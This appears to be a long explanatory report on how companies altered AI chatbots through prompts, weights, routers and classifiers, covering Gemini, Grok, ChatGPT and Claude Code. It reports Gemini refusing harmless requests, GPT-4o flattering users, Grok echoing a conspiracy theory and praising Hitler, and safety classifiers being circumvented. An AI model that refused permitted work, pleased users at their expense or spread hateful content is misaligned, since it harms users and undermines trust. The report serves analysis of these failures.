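Image models tend to repeat the stereotypes in their training images, so leaving a request unchanged does not make the result neutral. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, and every time it drew someone who appeared to be a young white man. The rewritten descriptions specified a suit and a city office but did not mention race, sex or age, so the image model supplied those.

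Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarizes an investigation by Wired, reports that early prototypes of Google's Gemini image generator produced racial stereotypes.

The bias can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that an early version drew more men than women for "a ceo", and warns that filtering the training pictures can make such biases worse. Filters for sexual content, for example, removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI loosened those filters for DALL·E 3, and people in that model's trial pictures were mostly white, young and female. An instruction that corrects one model may overcorrect the next, so a company needs to retest the instruction whenever it changes the model.

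### OpenAI had done it before

In July 2022 OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 to draw a wider range of people when a request such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The announcement says only that the technique worked "at the system level". According to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), the technique inserted words such as "Black" or "female" into requests without showing them to users.

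OpenAI described the rewriting in DALL·E 3 much more openly. ChatGPT was supposed to add details about people only if the request left them out. OpenAI tested whether it changed the right requests, as well as how varied the added descriptions were. The company compared several versions, using a combined accuracy score that is meaningful only for comparing them:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 60.8 |
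| Improved instructions | 64.0 |
| Improved instructions, plus a second rewrite by GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Improved instructions, plus a second rewrite by a smaller model trained for the task | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. That version relied only on ChatGPT's system prompt, so the company could change which people DALL·E 3 drew by editing a few sentences of configuration.

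The system card also warns that rewriting can change what a request means. In one example, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings. OpenAI published this four months before Google's problems with Gemini, so the general risk was already public.

### What users saw and what Google did

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people, using the Imagen 2 image model. By the third week, users were posting historical pictures from Gemini with obvious mistakes. The Verge asked for a picture of a US senator from the 1800s and got what appeared to be three women of color and an Asian American man. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* relays a report that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of a white man.

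On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, at least temporarily, as Morris (2024) reported that day in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also, "over time", become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

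Raghavan did not say whether the model became more cautious during development or after the launch. If it happened after the launch, Google presumably changed the live product, but he mentioned no such change.

In a note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the biased responses "completely unacceptable". According to Michigan Public (2024), he promised better launch processes, more thorough evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product misbehave.

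About six months later, in late August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced the return of pictures of people, together with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google started with paying subscribers writing in English and planned to add more users and languages gradually. TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024) also reports the limit to subscribers. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and carried out red-teaming. Because it changed the model and the tests together, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to any improvement.

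### What outsiders inferred

Google did not specify in its account how Gemini added diversity. Its term "tuning" can mean training a model further, but OpenAI also uses the word for editing a system prompt. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* calls Raghavan's account a "partial explanation".

Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into requests. Part of its evidence was a user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process, which is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible but false account of its own instructions. The Verge has a better example, in which Gemini introduced its pictures of senators as "featuring diverse US senators from the 1800s", although the user had not typed "diverse". The idea evidently came from the language model's side of the exchange,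 which makes it likely, but not certain, that the request was rewritten.

The most detailed account is *Google's Culture of Fear*, an openly partisan article by Solana that relies on unnamed employees. It describes a small language model used only to rewrite image requests, turning "Show me an auto mechanic" into several descriptions, each with a different ethnicity. Google reportedly trained this model on examples written by a larger model following several pages of diversity instructions.

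If this is right, the diversity rule was in the small model's weights, and Google would have had to retrain that model or work around it rather than just delete a sentence. That might help explain why Google switched the feature off instead of quickly making an exception for historical subjects, the fix Ars Technica suggested. Google may also have wanted more time for testing.

### A value choice, a broad instruction or too little testing

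Critics attributed the pictures to Google's politics. Google did make a value choice, which it defended, to show a range of people when someone requests a picture of a person walking a dog. But Raghavan also wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that, and that Google had not meant to refuse pictures of any group. The stated policy therefore does not explain the historical pictures or the refusals.

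An instruction that applied too widely explains the historical pictures well, and there is experimental evidence that such an instruction is enough to cause them. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) added short diversity instructions to historical requests for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion. Both models became less accurate, and DALL·E 3 drew Founding Fathers of several races. But a broad diversity instruction does not explain why Gemini refused to draw white people at all, which Google blamed on excessive caution.

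Google cofounder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*). Poor testing explains why the fault reached the public, but not where it came from. The three readings are therefore compatible: Google chose to show a range of people, carried out that choice too broadly and did not catch the mistake.

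Solana's sources dispute the last part, saying that colleagues warned the Gemini team about the problem before launch. If they are right, the main failure was releasing a product with a known fault, and more tests would have helped only if someone had acted on the results. Dave Willner, who used to run trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to do the work properly in the time available, though he was guessing from outside the company.

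### What a test set would have needed

A test that measured only diversity would have given the faulty Gemini a high score. OpenAI's twelvefold improvement for DALL·E 2 was a measure of this kind. Google needed requests with different right answers:

| Request | Right result | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| A person walking a dog, 20 times | A range of people across the 20 pictures | The image model's own bias |
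| A German soldier in 1943 | Almost always a white man | Diversity added to history |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | A white veterinarian | An explicit request changed or refused |
| A street scene in Reykjavik | A mix of people typical of the city | The same mix for every place |
| Tiny potato kings | No humans | People added where none belong |

Image models give different pictures for the same request, so testers have to run each request more than once. They also have to test the whole product, because testing Imagen 2 alone would miss any changes the language model made to the request.

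Wan and colleagues built the kind of test set for historical requests that Google lacked. Each of its 756 entries pairs a group of people in a historical event with the races or genders involved. A language model proposed the events and labeled them using Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

To score a picture on race, a program classifies the faces in it and checks whether the presence or absence of each of seven racial categories matches the historical record. If a group was entirely white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it correctly includes white people and omits four other categories, so it scores 5/7, or 71%.

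DALL·E 3 averaged 64.9% without a diversity instruction and 56.6% when the request ended with "from diverse racial groups". The number of wrong categories per picture rose from about two and a half to three. The model was often wrong about history even without the instruction, so removing it would not have made the model reliable. When the researchers kept the instruction and supplied relevant facts from Wikipedia, the score rose to 68.6%. Guessing race from drawn faces is crude, but the same program scored every version, so the comparison is more trustworthy than any single score. Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people.

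In early March 2024, Brin said Gemini should be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. A company can reach such a figure by fixing only the examples users complained about, so it also needs to test the system on requests its engineers did not see while making the fix.

### Who can see the rewritten request

Baum and Villasenor could tell where each bias came from because they had DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts. The language model added the word "diverse", and the image model produced the young white men. Gemini's critics had mainly the pictures, so they had to guess which part of the system was responsible.

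By 2025 OpenAI was giving developers the rewritten text with each picture, in a field called `revised_prompt`. Google let developers who used Imagen through its cloud service turn rewriting off. But chatbot users see the rewritten text only if the company displays it. Publishing the system prompt would reveal the general instruction, but as the two requests for rich people showed, users would still need the rewritten text to know how the instruction changed their own requests.

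## Grok, 2025: three changes to what a chatbot was told

Gemini's critics had to guess how Google altered their requests, but Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence) gave its own explanations for three embarrassing episodes with its chatbot Grok in 2025, blaming Grok's instructions each time. Grok has its own app and also replies publicly on X, the social network Musk owns, when a user tags @grok in a post.

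### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

xAI released Grok 3, which could search the web before answering, on February 17. Within a week, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits the discovery to an X user known as Wyatt Walls, who posted screenshots. The line mattered only to people who asked about misinformation, and they got a normal-looking answer with some evidence left out.

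xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that an employee made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and The Decoder (2025) reported the reversal on February 23.

Blaming the employee's background does not explain why one person could change the instructions for everybody. An outsider also found the line before xAI did, which is worrying. Babuschkin said xAI left its prompts open to users, but at the time users had to get the chatbot to reveal the text.

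### May: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. For a few hours, the bot kept bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white South African farmers, in unrelated replies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a similar answer to a question about a picture of a dog. When users complained, the bot apologized and immediately brought up South Africa again.

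On Thursday night xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not quote the instruction. Some of Grok's replies purportedly described it. One in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, mentions an instruction to accept white genocide as real. Nolan and Smith (2025) report another such reply in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*. These replies fit xAI's description but, like Gemini's account of its own instructions, are weak evidence of the exact wording.

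On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, attributing it to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect, because a version of the prompt obtained from Grok told it to be skeptical of mainstream narratives in general. But the replies about South Africa had largely stopped the day before. If the same edit caused both, xAI had probably not fully undone it by then.

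### Why one line can change every reply

A language model does not remember its instructions from one conversation to the next, so the company's program has to supply them again for every reply:

1. A user tags @grok under a post.
2. The program collects the post and the conversation around it.
3. It puts the system prompt in front of this text.
4. The model reads everything and writes the reply a word or part of a word at a time. Any earlier word can influence the next one.

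An edit to the system prompt can therefore affect every reply from the next one on, including replies it was not meant for. Suppose the online shop's program adds a customs fee only if the country is Norway, so Danish orders are unaffected. If the shop's chatbot has a prompt containing the sentence "Always explain the Norwegian customs fee", it may explain the fee to Danes too. An instruction with no clear condition might have led Grok to bring up South Africa in replies about baseball in the same way, but nobody outside xAI can tell without seeing the wording.

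Monitoring that counts crashes and errors would not detect an off-topic reply from Grok. PolitiFact describes Grok's replies on X as often shorter than 450 characters, so one about South African farms takes about as long to generate as one about baseball, and the server delivers both successfully.

xAI would have had to monitor the content of the replies. It could count how many mention South Africa when nothing in the conversation does. Suppose that normally happens once in 10,000 replies and rises to one in ten. In the next hundred replies, xAI would expect about ten cases instead of 0.01, which is more than enough for an alarm. A more general monitor could score whether each reply addresses the question. The February instruction would have passed both checks because the answers stayed on topic, so a narrow, well-written edit can last longer than a clumsy one.

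### July: old instructions come back

On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". PolitiFact reports that the company updated Grok's public instructions over that holiday weekend. The new instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 8 the bot on X praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". X stopped the bot's text replies that evening.

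Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated "an upstream code path", presumably code that prepares the text before the model reads it. The update brought back instructions that xAI had retired, and it was live for 16 hours. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports that xAI ruled out the underlying model as the cause of the behavior.

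xAI named three of the old instructions as the culprits:

- One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.
- Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines made Grok favor engaging replies over its core values and reinforce whatever views were already in the conversation, including hate speech. The second line is a problem on a social network because reflecting the tone of an extremist post means writing another extremist post. The same line would be reasonable in many other products. The online shop, for example, would want its chatbot to answer a French customer in French.

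xAI had left the retired instructions in its code, as Knight Capital had left Power Peg. Deleting them would have prevented the July failure.

xAI says it found the three lines through ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes. An engineer can give the model the same posts with and without a suspect line and compare the replies. Lines can act together, as flags can, so a full test of three lines needs eight versions of the prompt. xAI could have run some of these tests before the update, though it would have had to think of including hateful conversations.

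The company gave no figures from the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed, or whether the public instruction about political incorrectness made matters worse. xAI removed that instruction after the posts, but the New York Times later reported that xAI put it back on July 15. Musk's first explanation, on July 9, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That explanation fits the replies users provoked better than those Engadget says were unprompted.

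### A review rule that people could get around

xAI had a rule about prompt changes in May. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," the company wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The failure was therefore one of access and enforcement. Policy required a second person to review the edit, but the system let somebody publish it anyway. Babuschkin's account of February suggests the same weakness three months earlier, unless xAI introduced the review process only after that incident.

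xAI promised three remedies in May. The evidence that it carried them out is uneven:

| Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code and its history | xAI created the public collection, but its history appears to have been incomplete in July |
| Add checks so that employees cannot change the prompt without review | xAI has not publicly shown how these work |
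| Have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock | xAI noticed the July replies in the morning, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m. |

xAI's GitHub page listed prompts for both the chat assistant and the X bot in October 2025. IT-Online quotes the company's promise that people could comment on "every prompt change". But when software developer Simon Willison checked after the July failure, he reported that the "tell it like it is" line was missing from the published history. He also criticized xAI for updating the collection by hand. Published text is useful to outsiders only if it matches what the model receives.

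The July times do not prove that the monitoring team was absent, because the worst replies may have started late in the morning. But if xAI noticed them before noon, it took at least three hours to stop the bot. xAI later said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

xAI's promise to stop unreviewed prompt edits might not have prevented the July change, even if the company had kept it. That change was an update to code, and xAI did not call it unauthorized. A reviewer could have approved it without realizing that it would change the prompt.

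### What xAI has not explained

xAI did not identify the person who made the May edit or explain how that person got around the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not disclose what happened to the staff involved. Gizmodo wrote that the explanation left it with more questions.

Many people suspected Musk, who had promoted claims of white genocide. A month earlier, Grok had contradicted him on the subject. This gives him a possible motive, but no public evidence shows that he ordered or made the edit. The known facts are also consistent with an employee acting alone, perhaps to please him.

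Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, warned that publishing the prompts could be "transparency theater". She wanted companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision. Such a disclosure would give the reason for a change, which a prompt's text usually does not.

### Later trouble with Grok

A week after the Hitler posts, xAI changed the prompts of its new model, Grok 4, to correct two more faults, and this time it published the details of the new prompts. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. When a user asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the internet, found jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler". When a user asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said to match its answer to theirs. Both faults arose in situations the instructions did not cover, rather than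 from a bad instruction, and editing the prompt was the quickest repair.

In September 2025 the New York Times analyzed thousands of Grok's answers and found that xAI's changes had moved many of them to the right. In early summer, when asked which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016, Grok said it could not tell without more data. After xAI changed Grok's instructions in July, the chatbot blamed the left. That change was evidently deliberate, so a rule requiring approval would not have stopped it.

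In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk absurdly, for example by ranking him above LeBron James for fitness. Musk said users had manipulated it. The replies appeared around the release of a new model, Grok 4.1, so the new weights are another possible cause. There is no public evidence of a prompt edit.

The best-known problems between then and December 2026 had other causes. In July 2026, for example, a researcher reported that the programming tool Grok Build was uploading users' entire codebases to the company's storage. The company stopped it the same day by changing a setting on its servers.

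### Controlling who can change a prompt

Software companies already have ways to stop an employee from changing important code alone, and they can use them for prompts. The company first keeps the official prompt in a version control system, which records each change and its author. It can then add four controls:

| Control | How it works | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | The system refuses any change to the official copy that has not passed review | An edit made directly on the live service |
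| Two-person approval | Someone other than the author approves the final text, and any later edit cancels the approval | A bad edit approved by a careless colleague |
| Signed release | The release system adds a digital signature to the approved text, and the live service rejects text without a valid one | Instructions that other code adds after the signature check |
| Alert on differences | A monitor compares the instructions the model receives with the approved text | Bad instructions that were approved |

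In February, a protected branch with two-person approval would have forced the employee to persuade a colleague to approve the change. In May, a signature check would have stopped the change if the person got around review by editing the live service directly, but not if they were an administrator who could turn the check off. Very few people should be able to turn it off, and the system should alert others whenever someone does.

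The alert would have been the most useful control in July. Prompts are usually templates with gaps that a program fills in, and each finished prompt includes a different conversation. To allow for this, the monitor can put the same conversation into the approved template and compare the result with what the model received. This comparison would have revealed the three extra instructions at the first reply after the update, probably hours before anyone noticed the posts.

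As with feature flags, emergencies need an exception. An engineer working alone at 3:15 a.m. should be able to restore an earlier approved prompt but not publish new wording.

The four controls would not stop a change that the head of the company wants, because employees would probably approve it, but the controls would leave a record of who did. They also protect only the prompt. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had retrained the model or adjusted its output otherwise. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

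## ChatGPT, 2025: new weights, routers and classifiers behind an unchanged name

In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The new weights made ChatGPT flatter its users. About 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI was more open about this update than xAI had been about Grok, since outsiders could only guess whether xAI had retrained its model.

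OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The model also became sycophantic. It tried to please people even when that was bad for them, by endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger or encouraging rash decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

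### What OpenAI trained differently

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover accuracy, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

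The April update added a reward signal that used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible answer points out the flaw and another praises the plan. With invented scores out of ten, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets:

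| Answer | Main reward | User ratings | Total at 80% main, 20% ratings | Total at 60% main, 40% ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

In the example, training favors praise once the main reward's weight falls below two-thirds. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and separate tests can miss a problem that only the combination causes. If the main reward's weight starts at 90% and three adjustments each lower it by 10 points, any one of them leaves it at 80%, and training still favors the honest answer. All three together lower it to 60%, so training favors praise.

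OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and gave little detail. Willison (2025) found it thin but compared the company's longer follow-up to a good outage postmortem.

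### Four checks before release

OpenAI first scores a new model with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on math, coding, personality and general usefulness. The April model's results generally looked good, including those on behavior. But no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that research into release tests.

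Experienced staff then talk to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the April model felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

The safety tests mostly check whether a malicious user could get dangerous help, and how the model answers questions about suicide and health. A model that fails them can't launch, so the April model presumably passed. OpenAI also measured hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. These tests largely did not cover honest users with bad ideas.

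Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI therefore had good numbers, but a few testers were uneasy. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is any good. The testers' judgment did not depend on those ratings, which was a reason to give it more weight.

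The A/B test was in effect a canary release, but OpenAI monitored it for the wrong problems. OpenAI could have asked experts to read a sample of the trial conversations, with the users' permission, and look for bad ideas that the model had praised.

### A new prompt, then the old weights

After releasing the update to everyone, OpenAI monitored it for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. If OpenAI had held the rollout at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the faulty model instead of 500 million.

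Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. This was the fastest repair available, but only a partial one, since the weights still favored pleasing answers. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

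OpenAI made a series of commitments in May 2025. Its later releases give some evidence on most of them:

| Commitment | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy, and let behavior problems block a launch even if the numbers look good | In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests |
| Announce even subtle updates | The release notes record small changes, including an edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt on January 22, 2026 |
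| Explain each update's known limitations | Entries for a voice update and the o3-pro model did so in June 2025; entries for the Instant models in 2026 did not |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch | The model release notes to August 2026 mention no such trial |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI weighs it |

Monitoring also appears to have improved. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found that more content was being flagged.

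A mistake in January 2026 took longer to fix. OpenAI lets paying users choose how long a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, spends on a question. On January 10 it reduced the thinking time for two of these settings deliberately and for a third, Extended, by accident. It restored Extended on February 4. For those 25 days, users who chose Extended got less thinking time than before, although the model's name had not changed.

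New weights can also improve a model a great deal without a new name. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares it with the version from August 15, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject:

| Subject | August version: acceptable answers | October version: acceptable answers |
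|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI wrote the tests, graded them automatically and chose conversations likely to go wrong, so the percentages do not describe ordinary chats. Clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the gap is large enough that a hospital that had evaluated "GPT-5" for such conversations in September would have needed to repeat the evaluation in October. OpenAI announced the update on the day it began, but did not publish these results and the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) until 24 days later.

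### The router

A company can also change a chatbot's answers by sending questions to a different model. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. The router sends easy questions to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, and the user sees the name GPT-5 in both cases. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports four variants behind that name, plus an optional thinking mode.

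When GPT-5 launched, the router that switches between models failed for "a chunk of the day". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Hard questions had presumably gone to the fast model, and each model could still have passed all its own tests that day.

This failure should be easier to detect than flattery, because OpenAI can count how many messages go to each model without judging the answers. If one message in ten normally reaches the reasoning model and the share suddenly drops to zero, something has broken.

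Altman also said OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary". A router might, for example, score each message from 0 to 10 for difficulty and send those scoring 7 or more to the reasoning model. Lowering the boundary to 6 would give more people slow, careful answers and cost the company more, while raising it to 8 would save money but give some people worse answers. Either way, an engineer would change one number and none of the models.

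On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning for users of the free version and Go, its cheapest subscription, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI removed the feature "quietly" from hundreds of millions of users, though it mentioned the change in its release notes.

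One name can still cover several models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the GPT-6 introduced in the chat tab in October 2026 is a model called Sol for paying users and one called Luna for Free and Go users. Two people comparing GPT-6's answers may therefore be comparing different models.

### Routing sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced another use for the router. If ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

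Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies came from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI had started testing the router. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, he said that the router worked message by message and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder points out that the router's scope had grown from acute distress to sensitive and emotional topics in general. Users had also found that a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered some of their messages.

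On October 3 OpenAI changed the destination again. It said the router would now send these conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant, which handled them as well as the reasoning model did, and faster. Someone who sent the same distressed message to GPT-4o in August, late September and mid-October could therefore have got answers from three different models.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for overriding a user's choice of model if someone's life may be at risk, but that risk does not explain why users had to ask which model was answering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, intends users to see when its safety checks move a request from its Fable models to a different model.

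OpenAI later moved toward visible notices in its programming tool, Codex. In 2026 it rerouted some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex to prevent misuse in cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the notices appeared first in a test version of Codex and were due in other versions within days. At that stage the checks applied to whole accounts, so a suspicious account could lose access to the model even for harmless work, but OpenAI planned to judge most requests individually.

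### Where to set a classifier's threshold

A company's safety classifier has to detect a dangerous request before the company can reroute or block it. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more harmful messages but also stops more harmless ones.

The trade is harsher than it sounds because harmful messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is one in 10,000. Take a million messages, 100 of them harmful, and an invented classifier that scores from 0 to 1:

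| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages stopped | Share of stopped messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 1% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier lets through 99% of harmless messages, but 99 of every 100 messages it stops are harmless. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 45 more harmless messages for each additional harmful one, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 stops 600 more.

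The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the classifier only passes a message to a more careful model, a false alarm may do little harm, and a low threshold makes sense. If the classifier blocks the answer, false alarms leave 10,000 people without one. A company might accept even that if a single missed message could help someone build a biological weapon.

Companies adjust these settings on products already in use. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and said it was "tuning those thresholds".

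A change of this kind can also affect other companies' products. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns businesses that build on GPT-5 that it sorts their requests by risk. A business whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets errors and a warning email. If such requests continue, it loses access, usually after seven days. If OpenAI lowered the threshold for high risk, the online shop's chatbot could start to fail even though the shop had changed nothing.

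Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests to Claude Fable 5 as a safety margin. After Amazon researchers got around the model's protections against cyberattacks in June 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

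In August Anthropic loosened the biology checks. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so a patient who asked about a lab result got an answer from a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

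Retraining can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally stops harmful and ambiguous research requests, but it gave no figure for how many the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

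## Claude Code, 2026: a default, a bug and one line of prompt, and how to test for worse behavior

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, got worse for some users in March and April 2026, although the models behind it had not changed. Claude Code is a program that sends a developer's request to a Claude model, together with a system prompt and parts of the developer's files, and then carries out the edits and commands the model asks for. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in that program:

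| Change | Live in 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first and third changes were configuration, and the second was ordinary code. Anthropic had tested all three and found a small loss from the first and none from the other two.

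### What each change did

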